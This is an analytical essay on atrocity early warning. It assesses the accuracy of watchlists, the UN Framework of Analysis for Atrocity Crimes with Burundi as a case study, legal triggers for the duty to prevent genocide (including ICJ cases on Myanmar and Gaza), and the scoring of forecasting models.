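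The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* defends such numbers against the charge of false precision with evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year experiment in forecasting world events. Researchers rounded forecasters' probabilities to match the verbal categories that US intelligence analysts use, in which "very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20%. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate for forecasters at every skill level. The loss was greatest for very small probabilities, which are the ones that matter for mass killing. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, said that forecasters could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance, a distinction that a watchlist with two or three levels doesn't record.

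### How often they have been right

Few scores have been published. GPPAC (2018), a network of peacebuilding organisations, acknowledged that outsiders doubt the value of early warning partly because past predictions were inaccurate or missed important events.

Unusually, Crisis Group has published partial figures on how often its alerts proved right. It issued 67 conflict risk alerts in 2019. In Africa, where it thought its alerts had done best, events in the following month bore out ten of 33 (30%), compared with one of four in Latin America. Crisis Group also listed eight successes in the Middle East and North Africa, without the total number of alerts there, and gave no count for Asia or Europe. In total, at least 19 of the 67 alerts (28%) were successes.

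Crisis Group decided for itself which alerts had come true, and escalations in countries already at war are far more common than new mass killings, so the 28% figure doesn't measure how well experts would forecast atrocities. CrisisWatch also missed many deteriorations. It recorded 164 in 2019, and even if each alert had come before a different one, about 97 would have had no alert.

An alert can also look like a false alarm because it helped prevent the violence it warned about. In 2018 Crisis Group issued six risk alerts as forces backed by the Saudi-led coalition advanced on the Yemeni port of Hodeida. The coalition stopped short of attacking the city, and in December the two sides agreed to a ceasefire there. Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy at the time, praised Crisis Group for drawing attention to the danger. Most of those alerts would be errors in a simple count. But Crisis Group chose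 this example for its own anniversary brochure, and nobody can know whether the coalition would have attacked without the alerts.

The tiers used by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect allow a rougher check. *R2P Monitor March 2023* (2023) put five countries at Imminent Risk: Ethiopia, Mozambique, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. War broke out in Sudan the following month. *R2P Monitor March 2024* (2024) moved Sudan and Ethiopia up to Current Crisis. South Sudan was still at Imminent Risk in *R2P Monitor December 2024* (2024) but had moved up by mid-2026. It is impressive that three of the five moved up, though the Centre judged both the risk and the outcome, and all five countries had seen serious violence before. The March 2023 list also did not include Haiti or Nicaragua, which were both under Current Crisis a year later.

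We have only an early impression of how well the opinion pool worked. In 2015, Ulfelder thought it was too soon to grade the pool, which had run for little more than a year with a modest number of participants. He was encouraged that it had picked out Iraq and Myanmar early in 2014, since they came closest to a new state-led mass killing that year. But neither clearly had one, so both were false alarms on a strict yes-or-no count. The pool's forecasts may also have been too high. The four in the Chad article add up to 0.91, or almost one expected new mass killing in those countries alone. That is a lot if the forecasts covered a single year, since the whole world has one or two a year.

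### Campaigners as forecasters

The organisations that publish these watchlists also campaign about the countries they list. According to Crisis Group's account of its history, its founders wanted its staff to spot coming conflicts and its board to mobilise governments. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) also describes mobilising governments over countries at risk as part of the Centre's work. A group trying to get governments to act has a reason to choose the more alarming of two plausible readings, and little reason to announce that a danger has passed.

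Over CrisisWatch's first 16 years, deteriorations outnumbered improvements by more than four to one. Crisis Group put this down mainly to a less stable world and to improvements being harder to see from one month to the next, because they tend to be gradual. But it also accepted that experts who look for risks may be biased towards bad news. We can't tell from the ratio alone how much each explanation contributes.

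However, campaigners' wish to help neglected people leads them to places that others ignore. Crisis Group was reporting growing security risks in Cameroon from 2009, when the country got little media attention and the separatist war in its English-speaking regions was still years away. Campaigners also risk their reputations if their alarms keep proving false, although this matters less when hardly anyone tracks their accuracy.

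### Countries that stay on the list

Of the 12 situations that the Global Centre listed under Current Crisis in March 2023, ten were still there in mid-2026, and the other two had moved down to Imminent Risk. Yemen was listed under Imminent Risk on both dates, more than three years apart. Some countries do leave watchlists. The Centre has archived 16 situations, and Sierra Leone and Liberia, which appeared regularly in CrisisWatch in its early years, had dropped out by 2020. The Centre also can't reasonably remove Myanmar or Ukraine while the atrocities there continue.

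A list that barely changes is little help to an official deciding what to do differently this month. The US Institute of Peace report *Preventing Genocide* warns that prevention is almost certain to fail if officials can't tell a warning from the "noise" of regular reporting. CrisisWatch, the International Crisis Group's monthly conflict tracker, reduces this problem by singling out a few situations each month. For May 2026 it flagged 12 conflict risks, according to Channel Africa's *Latest monthly conflict tracker from the International Crisis Group*. But 11 of them were linked to the Middle East, where a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran was holding, so many of those alerts would probably prove right or wrong together, depending on whether the ceasefire lasted.

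## Weighing a checklist of indicators without a numerical cut-off

A watchlist gives experts' conclusions about a country but often doesn't show what they looked for. A checklist sets out what to look for in advance, so analysts working on different countries at least ask the same questions. The best known is the *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014), by the UN's joint office on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect. It lists signs of danger but leaves analysts to judge how much each one matters, and it sets no score or number of signs at which a country counts as "high-risk".

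### Fourteen risk factors

The framework has 14 risk factors, each with its own indicators. Eight factors are common to all atrocity crimes: instability, past abuses, weak state structures, motives, capacity, a lack of mitigating factors, preparatory action and triggering events. Of the other six, two apply only to genocide, two only to crimes against humanity and two only to war crimes. The version that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon sent to the General Assembly and the Security Council (United Nations, 2016) lists 143 indicators, 83 for the common factors and 60 for the specific ones.

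Preparatory action (factor 7) has 14 indicators. Six concern a state's preparations: imposing emergency laws, interfering with vital institutions, strengthening its security forces or turning them on a group, buying large quantities of arms, supporting militias, and taking control of communications. Five concern the people at risk: growing abuses or new discriminatory laws, more violence against women and children, forced removal to camps or ghettos, destruction of essential goods, and the marking of people or their property by group. The other three are the expulsion of aid groups and journalists, the politicisation of identity and past events, and hate speech.

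Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. Many governments buy arms or pass emergency laws without going on to kill civilians, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for marking the homes of one ethnic group.

Triggering events (factor 8) may set off violence even if they seem unrelated to atrocities. Ten of the 12 indicators are a sudden troop deployment or outbreak of fighting, a conflict spilling over from a neighbouring country, an abrupt change of power, an attack on a leader, a religious event or insult, incitement, a census or election, an economic shock, the discovery of natural resources, and the commemoration of past crimes. The other two are international measures that a state sees as a threat to its sovereignty, and efforts to hold people accountable for past crimes. Sanctions or a prosecution in response to a warning could therefore count as further signs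 of risk.

### How to combine the signs

The United Nations gives analysts few rules for combining indicators. It does not rank them, because their importance depends on the context, although it calls armed conflict the strongest contributing factor. It does not require any particular one, because genocide and crimes against humanity can happen in peacetime and analysts may be unable to confirm a factor that is present. The UN wants them to warn even without that confirmation. More factors and indicators mean more risk, but how the factors interact matters more than their number. The UN also expects analysts to allow for local history and culture, and to watch for signs that are not on the list.

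War crimes have 28 specific indicators and genocide has 14, so simply adding up the indicators would give war crimes twice the weight for reasons unrelated to danger.

The UN acknowledges that some of the risk factors exist in many societies where no atrocities have occurred, perhaps because local institutions are resilient, leaders have no motive, or there has been no triggering event. It also states that atrocity crimes rarely happen when all or most of the factors are absent. If both statements are right, the framework probably has a high hit rate and low precision, but the UN gives no figures for either.

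The UN's earlier checklist, the 2009 *Analysis Framework* from the Office of the UN Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, covers only genocide. It has eight categories, including relations between groups, illegal arms, leaders' motives, genocidal acts and evidence of intent to destroy a group. It too leaves the categories unranked, and tells analysts to consider their cumulative effect and not to treat missing information as a sign of safety. The 2014 framework moved the evidence of intent into a separate factor specific to genocide. This makes sense for early warning because intent often comes to light only after the crime.

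### The case against a number

The best reason to leave out a cut-off is that the same development can mean different things in different places. The 2009 checklist gives two opposite examples of triggering events. A government may attack a group because the opposition is growing stronger and frightens it, or because the opposition is collapsing and the government sees a chance to eliminate it. A formula that gave opposition strength a single positive or negative weight would get one of these cases wrong. However, an indicator that counts as a warning whichever way it moves is very hard to prove wrong.

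One grave sign can also outweigh many mild ones. Chaloka Beyani, the UN Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, described such a case in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's interview *EVAP Ep 55 Special Adviser Beyani* (2026). In his account, the strategy in Sudan's Darfur region in the early 2010s was to contain African communities in displacement camps. When the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, besieged El Fasher and captured it in October 2025, his office concluded that containment had turned into extermination. Darfur already had ethnic violence and a history of atrocities, so a tally of indicators might barely have changed. Beyani and his African Union counterpart responded with a joint statement to the UN Human Rights Council. But he inferred the shift partly from the massacres, so the case is better evidence about judging how grave a sign is than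 about early warning.

Governments could also try to stay below a published cut-off. Burundi's government forced the UN human rights office there to close in February 2019 and did not cooperate with UN investigators. If the UN had only counted confirmed indicators, any indicator the government hid would have made the country look safer. Foreign governments might also use a cut-off as a reason to wait. If it were 60 indicators, they could cite a count of 55 to justify waiting, despite their legal duty to prevent genocide.

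These arguments work well against a number that a country must reach before anyone responds, but less well against one that only sets the point at which a response becomes mandatory. The UN could require senior officials to review every country above a certain count and still let analysts raise the alarm about any country below it. One grave sign would then be enough for a warning, even if the country's count was low.

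Without a numerical cut-off, officials can also always excuse inaction by calling the evidence inconclusive. Beyani said that his office sends the Secretary-General a note setting out the indicators, the risks and its recommended action. The Secretary-General may act on the note or pass it to the Security Council, as happened with Sudan and South Sudan, but no level of risk obliges him to do either. The office rarely speaks in public, partly to give the Secretary-General time to act.

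### Burundi in 2019

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on Burundi* (2019) applied the framework's eight common factors to Burundi ahead of its 2020 elections. The three commissioners found all eight and listed 53 of the 83 indicators as present.

| Common risk factor | Indicators in the framework | Listed as present in Burundi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Armed conflict or other instability | 11 | 7 |
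| 2. Record of serious violations | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Weak state structures | 10 | 5 |
| 4. Motives or incentives | 9 | 7 |
| 5. Capacity to commit atrocities | 8 | 5 |
| 6. Absence of mitigating factors | 11 | 7 |
| 7. Preparatory action | 14 | 7 |
| 8. Triggering events | 12 | 7 |
| **Total** | **83** | **53** |

Armed conflict was not among the 53, so a rule that required it would have passed over Burundi.

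The number 53 is less precise than it sounds. The commission counted the irregular transfer of power in 2015 twice, as a sign of instability and as a triggering event, although it was four years old by then. Propaganda against political opponents also appears twice, under preparatory action and under triggering events. Another indicator was an upcoming election, which most democracies regularly have. A simple count also leaves out the other 30 indicators, which the commission judged partially present. There is no baseline either, so we can't tell whether 53 is alarming unless someone applies the same checklist to peaceful countries.

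The commission wrote that the risk factors did not show how likely atrocity crimes were, or when and in what form they might occur. It called for close monitoring and regular risk assessments, and asked members of the Security Council to keep Burundi on the Council's programme of work.

The commission's report gave no level of risk, which left journalists to supply their own. VOA (2019) reported the commission as saying that Burundi was "primed for a genocide", which goes much further than the written report. The commission had applied only the common factors, not the two specific to genocide. It also described the abuses as essentially political, and the Genocide Convention does not protect political groups.

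According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, the government stepped up its repression of opponents, journalists and human rights defenders before the vote in May 2020. President Pierre Nkurunziza died suddenly that June, and Évariste Ndayishimiye, who had won the election, took office ten days later. Genocide did not follow. In September the commission warned that all the structural risk factors remained. APAnews' *UN maintains diplomatic pressure on Burundi* reported that a later update still found all eight common factors under the new president, although some indicators had changed.

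The 2019 assessment is almost impossible to score as a hit or a false alarm because the commission had already concluded that crimes against humanity were taking place in Burundi before it assessed the risk of atrocity crimes.

### Would two assessors agree?

There appears to be no published study in which separate teams applied the UN framework to the same country and compared their answers. Human rights researchers test for this kind of agreement in other work. *IRR*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes how the group checks whether people sort testimony and other material into fixed categories in the same way.

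A test of the UN framework would have to allow for agreement by luck. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, does this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two assessors each marked 53 of the 83 indicators as present at random, they would agree on about 54% of the list. If they instead agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

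The Burundi report suggests where assessors might differ. One indicator is an ideology based on the supremacy of a particular identity. The commission marked it as present because the ruling party saw itself as the embodiment of truth, but another assessor might have reserved it for ethnic or religious supremacy. The commission's later assessments of Burundi don't show whether separate assessors would agree, because its members already had their own earlier answers. Two assessors who marked the same 53 indicators could still disagree about what to do next, since the UN has no rule for drawing a conclusion from them.

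### Proposals for updating the framework

Clearer instructions for measuring each indicator would probably help assessors agree. *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (D'Alessandra and Gildea, Stimson Center, 2022) recommends adding guidance on how to detect indicators. For example, analysts might track a government's investment in surveillance equipment or monitor online platforms for dehumanising speech.

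D'Alessandra and Gildea examined six of the 14 risk factors and proposed changes to their indicators. The list for capacity (factor 5) omits the ability to track and target victims, although Myanmar's authorities have used surveillance drones and phone-cracking software against citizens. For motives (factor 4), they suggested considering how unequal access to technology might deepen grievances. For preparatory action, they wanted analysts to consider AI surveillance, but warned against treating its growing and lawful use as a threat in itself. Analysts should check whether a country has safeguards on its use. This matters because an indicator that nearly every country meets lengthens the checklist without helping analysts tell countries apart.

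The UN had not revised the framework by mid-2026. The Secretary-General's April 2026 report, *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect*, still recommends the 2014 indicators. In the June interview with the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Beyani said that his office might not seek a revision in the current geopolitical climate because the Security Council had adopted the text. However, the 2016 document is a letter from Ban asking for the framework to be brought to Council members' attention, which is not the same as adoption. Beyani's office treats the framework as "living". Experts met in December 2025 to discuss how to apply it to newer dangers such as climate change, and the office is preparing guidance notes, including one on gender-related hate speech. This is easier because the framework has no scoring rule, so analysts can consider a new danger without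 recalculating a cut-off.

### The US government's framework

The US government's version, the State Department and USAID's *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (a working draft from 2015), relies even less on counting. It grew out of a two-month fellowship that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum gave to Annie Bird, a State Department adviser. It directs analysts to identify who has, or might develop, the motive, means and opportunity to attack civilians on a large scale. Analysts then identify which groups these potential perpetrators might target, and who else is helping them or holding them back.

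The perpetrators' motive affects the choice of response. Some use violence to get something else, such as land or loot, and making violence less worthwhile may persuade them to pursue it another way. Others see a group's existence as a threat. This may not deter them, and according to the draft, protecting civilians may require defeating them outright. Adding up indicators would not reveal this difference in motive, even though it could determine the choice between sanctions and military force.

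Analysts finish by describing three to five "atrocity dynamics". Each covers an important actor, the grievances or interests they use to mobilise followers, and any event or period that raises the danger or offers a chance of prevention. Analysts also set out plausible scenarios, developments to monitor and recommendations. The scenarios need not be the most likely ones, because an unlikely attack that would kill very many people may still deserve attention. Including unlikely scenarios helps with planning, but it means a frightening scenario is not in itself evidence of high risk.

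The US Holocaust Memorial Museum refers users of its statistical ranking to the 2022 update, the Atrocity Risk Assessment Framework. *Before Genocide* (Frankowski, 2024), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applied that framework to Rwanda before the 1994 genocide and found 18 of its 21 risk factors present. Frankowski judged five factors redundant and the economic part weak, and thought the framework's complexity might limit its use. The Rwanda result is weaker evidence for the framework than it looks, because an assessor who knows that genocide followed may recognise the signs more readily, and because Rwanda is one of the cases from which researchers learned what to look for. A fairer test would include countries that looked similar but had no mass killing.

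It is also unclear how often these assessments have affected decisions. The Alliance for Peacebuilding (2023) wanted the government to give examples of how it had used the framework and how the results had informed its diplomacy and programmes.

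## Fixing the trigger by law or by prior commitment

Rankings and checklists do not oblige anyone to act. An official can read that a country ranks near the top of a list, or that it shows 53 of the UN framework's 83 common indicators, and still decide to wait. Some lawyers and humanitarian planners conclude that a threshold is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what must happen when a country crosses it.

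The best argument for fixing the trigger in advance is that governments judge more fairly before a crisis than during one. Before a crisis, they can agree that preventing genocide justifies costly action. Once it begins, the likely perpetrator may be an ally or a weapons customer, and the evidence is usually uncertain enough to excuse delay. A government that decides case by case will often conclude that the evidence falls just short, and a binding rule makes that conclusion harder to reach. Promising a response may also deter killers, who otherwise have little reason to fear one.

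In two American decisions, officials' willingness to use the word "genocide" depended on whether they thought it would oblige them to act. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, a Pentagon discussion paper advised caution about the word because using it might commit the government to "do something". In 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the killing in Darfur genocide, but told senators in the same testimony that this required no new action. These decisions support the case for binding rules, but they also show the main weakness of such rules, which is that people who don't want to act can deny that the threshold has been reached.

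### When the duty to prevent genocide begins

States that join the Genocide Convention promise to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The most important ruling on what prevention requires came from the International Court of Justice (2007), the UN court for disputes between states, in a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia. It concerned the town of Srebrenica. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims there in July 1995.

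The Court held that the duty begins as soon as a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. A government therefore can't protect itself by ignoring its own intelligence reports. In principle, a published alert could help prove that the government should have known. But the Court did not attach a probability to "serious risk", so it is unclear whether a 7.5% chance of mass killing, the Early Warning Project's estimate for India, would be enough, even if the killing were certain to be genocide.

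From that moment, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the genocide. It does not have to succeed, but it can't excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have prevented what one could not. It must also stay within international law, so the duty does not give it a right to invade.

The threshold is the same for every state, but what a state must do once the threshold is met depends on its capacity to influence the likely killers. The Court mentioned the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links to the killers. A government that arms and pays them may therefore have to do a great deal more in response to the same warning than one on another continent, which may have to do very little.

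Serbia had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serbs because it had supported them with money and weapons. The judges lacked proof that Serbia's leaders knew a genocide was coming, so they did not find Serbia complicit. But they thought the leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take Srebrenica, given the hatred between the two sides. Serbia could not show that it had done anything to stop those forces. Gattini (2007) notes in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* that the Court found, by 12 votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent and punish genocide. The killing took place outside Serbia, but Crimes of War (2007) points out that this did not release Serbia from its duty.

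Two features of the ruling weakened it as a trigger. First, a state that ignored a serious risk was in breach only if genocide then took place. Since most warnings are false alarms, a government that ignored all of them would usually not be in breach. Second, Serbia paid no compensation because, according to Law Times, nothing showed that the genocide had resulted from Serbia's failure to use its influence.

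### "Manifestly failing"

At the 2005 World Summit, UN members adopted a different test for collective action. They said they were prepared to act through the Security Council, including by force, if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity.

| | Duty to prevent genocide | Collective action under the 2005 text |
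|---|---|---|
| **Crimes** | Genocide | All four atrocity crimes |
| **Threshold** | Serious risk that a state knows of or should know of | National authorities manifestly failing to protect people |
| **Who responds** | Each state, according to its influence | The Security Council |
| **Response** | All reasonably available lawful means | Decided case by case |
| **Legal force** | Binding under the Convention | A political commitment |

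The 2005 test covers more crimes but is much harder to meet in time. A government usually has to be failing already before anyone can call its failure manifest, whereas a risk can be serious before anyone has been killed. The words "case by case" also leave the Council free to do nothing. The United States wanted that freedom, and weeks before the summit its ambassador, John Bolton, wrote to other governments that it would not accept a legal obligation to intervene.

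The Council has used its discretion unevenly. In March 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that condemned the Syrian government's repression and raised the possibility of further measures. A binding threshold would make such differences harder to justify, but the permanent members would have to agree to it, and they have the most discretion to lose.

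### Myanmar

The Court returned to the duty to prevent in November 2026. The Gambia had sued Myanmar in 2019 over the army's 2017 "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the Court accepted that these operations killed at least 10,000 people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh.

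Myanmar argued that it had been fighting terrorism after an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that the attacks had taken place but found that much of what the army did was inconsistent with a counter-insurgency campaign. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) lists some of the evidence: soldiers targeted children and attacked Rohingya villages while leaving other villages nearby untouched, and the authorities resettled non-Rohingya communities on the cleared land.

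In the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. By the same margin, they found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces in the attacks. The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought it might have been trying to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively rather than destroy them. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

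The "serious risk" test was easy to apply in this case because a government whose own soldiers are leading the attacks can't plausibly say it was unaware of the danger. The judges mainly disagreed about whether the killing amounted to genocide. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic says the majority formally kept the Court's strict standard of proof but was more flexible about evidence than in earlier cases. The judgment also did not settle what other governments should have done in 2017, including China, which had close ties to Myanmar's generals but was not a party to the case.

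The judgment came nine years after the killings, too late to prevent them. Courts can act faster through provisional measures, which are binding orders made while a case continues. The ICJ issued them against Myanmar in January 2020, ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case. The Jerusalem Post's *World Court orders Myanmar to impose measures to protect Rohingya* quoted the Court as finding the Rohingya still "at serious risk of genocide". *ICJ*, a page by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, reports that the Court found Myanmar had violated the order to preserve evidence.

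### Gaza and the states that supply weapons

In December 2023, South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. It pointed to the number of people killed, the restrictions on food, water and medicine, and statements by Israeli leaders that it took as evidence of intent. Israel replied that it was defending itself against Hamas, which had killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. It said that it let in aid and warned civilians to leave, and that its leaders' statements did not reflect government policy.

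The Court ordered provisional measures after four weeks, and added to them in March and May 2024. It had to find only that the rights at stake were plausible and faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. Joan Donoghue, its president at the time, later explained that the Court had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that genocide itself was plausible, as many people had thought.

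South Africa's next filing is due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar's case took nearly two years from the last written submission to judgment. At that pace, the Court would issue its final decision on Gaza in 2031. Rights groups cited in the article say Israel has not fully complied with the 2024 orders.

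The duty to prevent could affect other governments much sooner. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024, arguing that Germany kept arming Israel despite knowing of a serious risk of genocide. Germany answered that it examined every licence carefully and that its exports had fallen sharply. The Court declined to order provisional measures, by 15 votes to one, noting that the value of German licences had dropped from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. But it refused Germany's request to throw out the case, and reminded all states of their duties when they supply arms to a country at war.

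Germany tried again in September 2026, arguing that the judges had no jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026). *Schrödinger's Breach* (McIntyre, 2026) examines the procedural puzzles in that hearing. One is that the Court doesn't normally decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that isn't a party. Under the 2007 ruling, Germany could have failed to prevent genocide only if genocide took place, so the judges would seemingly have to decide whether Israel committed it, without Israel taking part.

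Judges might now be able to hold a supplier responsible for ignoring a serious risk of genocide without first deciding whether genocide occurred. According to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026), the Court recognises that a state may breach its duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it. If a breach no longer depends on genocide taking place, governments would have much less to gain by gambling that a warning is false.

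National courts have mostly dealt with a threshold found in many countries' arms export rules, which forbid exports if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the weapons in serious violations of the laws of war. This risk is easier to establish than a risk of genocide because nobody has to infer an intent to destroy a group.

In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court found such a risk and ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The government argued that Israel needed the jets to defend itself against regional threats, and that foreign policy was a matter for ministers. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court agreed that ministers had to make the assessment, but it gave them six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the exports halted in the meantime.

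The British government accepted in September 2024 that there was a clear risk, and suspended about 30 of its 350 licences for Israel. It exempted F-35 parts supplied through an international pool, because it thought withholding them would disrupt the whole programme and endanger international security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exemption and argued that Britain's duty to prevent genocide had begun. The government said it had found no serious risk of genocide. In June 2025 the High Court dismissed the challenge, holding that the decision belonged to ministers accountable to Parliament.

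Britain's clear-risk test is official guidance, which ministers must consider but may depart from for good reason. They did so by exempting the F-35, so the most important exports continued even though the government agreed that Israel had reached the threshold. The duty to prevent genocide is binding, but the government itself judged whether its duty had begun. A binding threshold constrains a government much more when someone else decides whether a case has reached it, or when exports stop while the government decides, as in the Netherlands.

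### Money released by a flood forecast

Humanitarian agencies have gone furthest in removing this discretion. Under a scheme for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund agrees beforehand which forecast will trigger funding, how much money agencies will get, and what they will do with it. In the 2020 version, a longer-range forecast of severe flooding was the signal for agencies to prepare. The fund released the money when the government's five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level at one gauging station.

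The river forecast reached that level in July 2020, and the fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not receive it. The fund released another $6.2 million in July 2024.

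Serious flooding followed both times, so neither release was a false alarm. But two cases are too few to show much about the error rate. Even if half of all releases were false alarms, two in a row would be correct a quarter of the time.

Automatic schemes can also miss disasters. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that used a computer model to decide on payouts. In 2016 the model estimated that drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payout, when about 6.7 million needed food aid. The model was set up for a slower-maturing maize than most farmers had planted. The agency corrected this, overrode the original result and agreed to pay about $8 million, but only months after the government had declared an emergency.

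### Why killers are harder to plan for than rivers

Unlike a river, a government planning to kill civilians can change its behavior in response to a published threshold. President Obama warned in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a "red line". The Syrian government killed far more civilians with ordinary bombs and shells, which his warning did not cover. When a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Obama asked Congress to approve a military strike, then accepted a Russian-backed deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The threat therefore had some effect on chemical weapons but little on the killing as a whole, and Obama had not bound himself to carry it out.

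Potential victims can react too. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2008 that the prospect of foreign intervention encourages weak groups to rebel, which provokes the massacres that intervention is supposed to prevent. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that there was little evidence that this generally happens. Rebels usually have stronger reasons to fight, and foreign help is too unreliable to count on. But an automatic promise of troops would make help more reliable, so Kuperman's objection is stronger against a fixed trigger than against the present system.

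Forecasters also have daily river measurements going back decades and see a large flood every few years, so they can test a threshold before anyone relies on it. Genocide is too rare for that, and perpetrators have most reason to hide the clearest evidence of it, their intent. A false flood alarm also does less harm, because a poor family still has $53. Sanctions imposed on a false alarm can impoverish the people they were supposed to protect, and sending troops can start a war.

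Automatic release of funds therefore seems best suited to the cheapest responses to atrocity risk. A fund could pay for human rights monitors or local mediators as soon as independent analysts reported agreed warning signs, without waiting for donors to debate whether genocide was coming. A government could still keep the monitors out, as Burundi did with UN monitors, but it would gain little by triggering a payment, and a false alarm would do little harm.

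## Are the risk estimates right?

A fund that released money whenever a country's estimated risk of mass killing passed 5% would need those estimates to be roughly right. Few atrocity forecasters have scored their published forecasts against what happened. Those scores are less reliable than they appear, partly because forecasters sometimes disagree about whether an event has happened.

### One list, three scores

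Goldsmith and Butcher scored the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list of fifteen countries for 2011–15 against three records of what happened: public warnings by the UN's special advisers on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect, Genocide Watch's judgements of which countries had reached the stage of "extermination", and the Political Instability Task Force's dataset of genocides and politicides.

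| Record of events | Countries with an event | Of these, on the list | Hit rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 | 33% | 27% | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 27% | 0.81 |
| Task Force dataset | 2 | 1 | 50% | 7% | 0.96 |

Picking 15 of the project's 142 countries at random would catch about 11% of events, so the list did three to five times better than chance.

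The UN result should be slightly better than the table shows. The UN advisers warned about Burundi, ninth on the list, in 2015. Goldsmith and Butcher count Burundi as a hit when they compare their list with a rival one, but leave it out of their main results. With Burundi, the list included five of the 13 countries the advisers warned about, or 38%. However, a UN warning is itself a judgement that people are in danger, so agreement with it is weaker evidence for the model than a match with actual killings.

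The Genocide Watch result has a timing problem. All four hits (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Syria and Uganda) date from 2011. The model's data ended in 2010, so the hits are some evidence of its quality, but the project didn't publish its list until August 2012, too late for anyone to use it to prevent those killings. The Central African Republic is a better example of early warning. It was at the top of the list, and the Task Force recorded an onset there in 2013. According to Goldsmith and Butcher, Crisis Group began to signal serious concern only after a coup that year.

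The AUC of 0.96 comes from a rerun of the program, not from the scores behind the published list. The project had not saved its original risk scores, so Goldsmith and Butcher ran the program again, and newer software gave slightly different results. Pairing each of the two countries that had onsets with each of the 140 that did not gives 280 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9643 means that the rerun ranked the onset country higher in 270 of them. At most ten countries without an onset, plus the other onset country, can therefore have ranked above Iraq, which puts Iraq 12th or higher. Iraq was not among the fifteen countries on the published list, so the ranking behind that list had an AUC of at most 0.95. The two AUCs could be almost the same, even though the rerun's top fifteen includes both genocides and the published list includes only one.

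### Against a rival list, and five years later

Harff and her colleague Ted Robert Gurr published their own lists for 2011, 2013 and 2015. The lists named 57 countries in total, counting repeats, and the UN advisers issued warnings about seven of them (12%) in the year concerned. Counted the same way, the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list named 45 countries, and the advisers issued warnings about eight (18%). Goldsmith and Butcher give 15% for Harff and Gurr, but they added up the false alarms incorrectly, getting 40 when their yearly figures total 50. Goldsmith and Butcher found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of forecasts. The Project's list did at least as well with fewer countries, which is useful for organisations with few analysts.

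Both models look weaker in a second comparison. Goldsmith and Butcher took 20 countries that Harff and Gurr had identified as at risk and tested how well each model ranked them. For UN warnings, the AUC was 0.73 for Harff and Gurr and 0.68 for the Atrocity Forecasting Project. For Genocide Watch's events it was 0.43 and 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The project did well only on the Task Force's events, with 0.94 against 0.53. The drop suggests that much of a worldwide AUC comes from ranking troubled countries above quiet ones, which a diplomat could do without a model, but twenty countries are too few to support firm conclusions.

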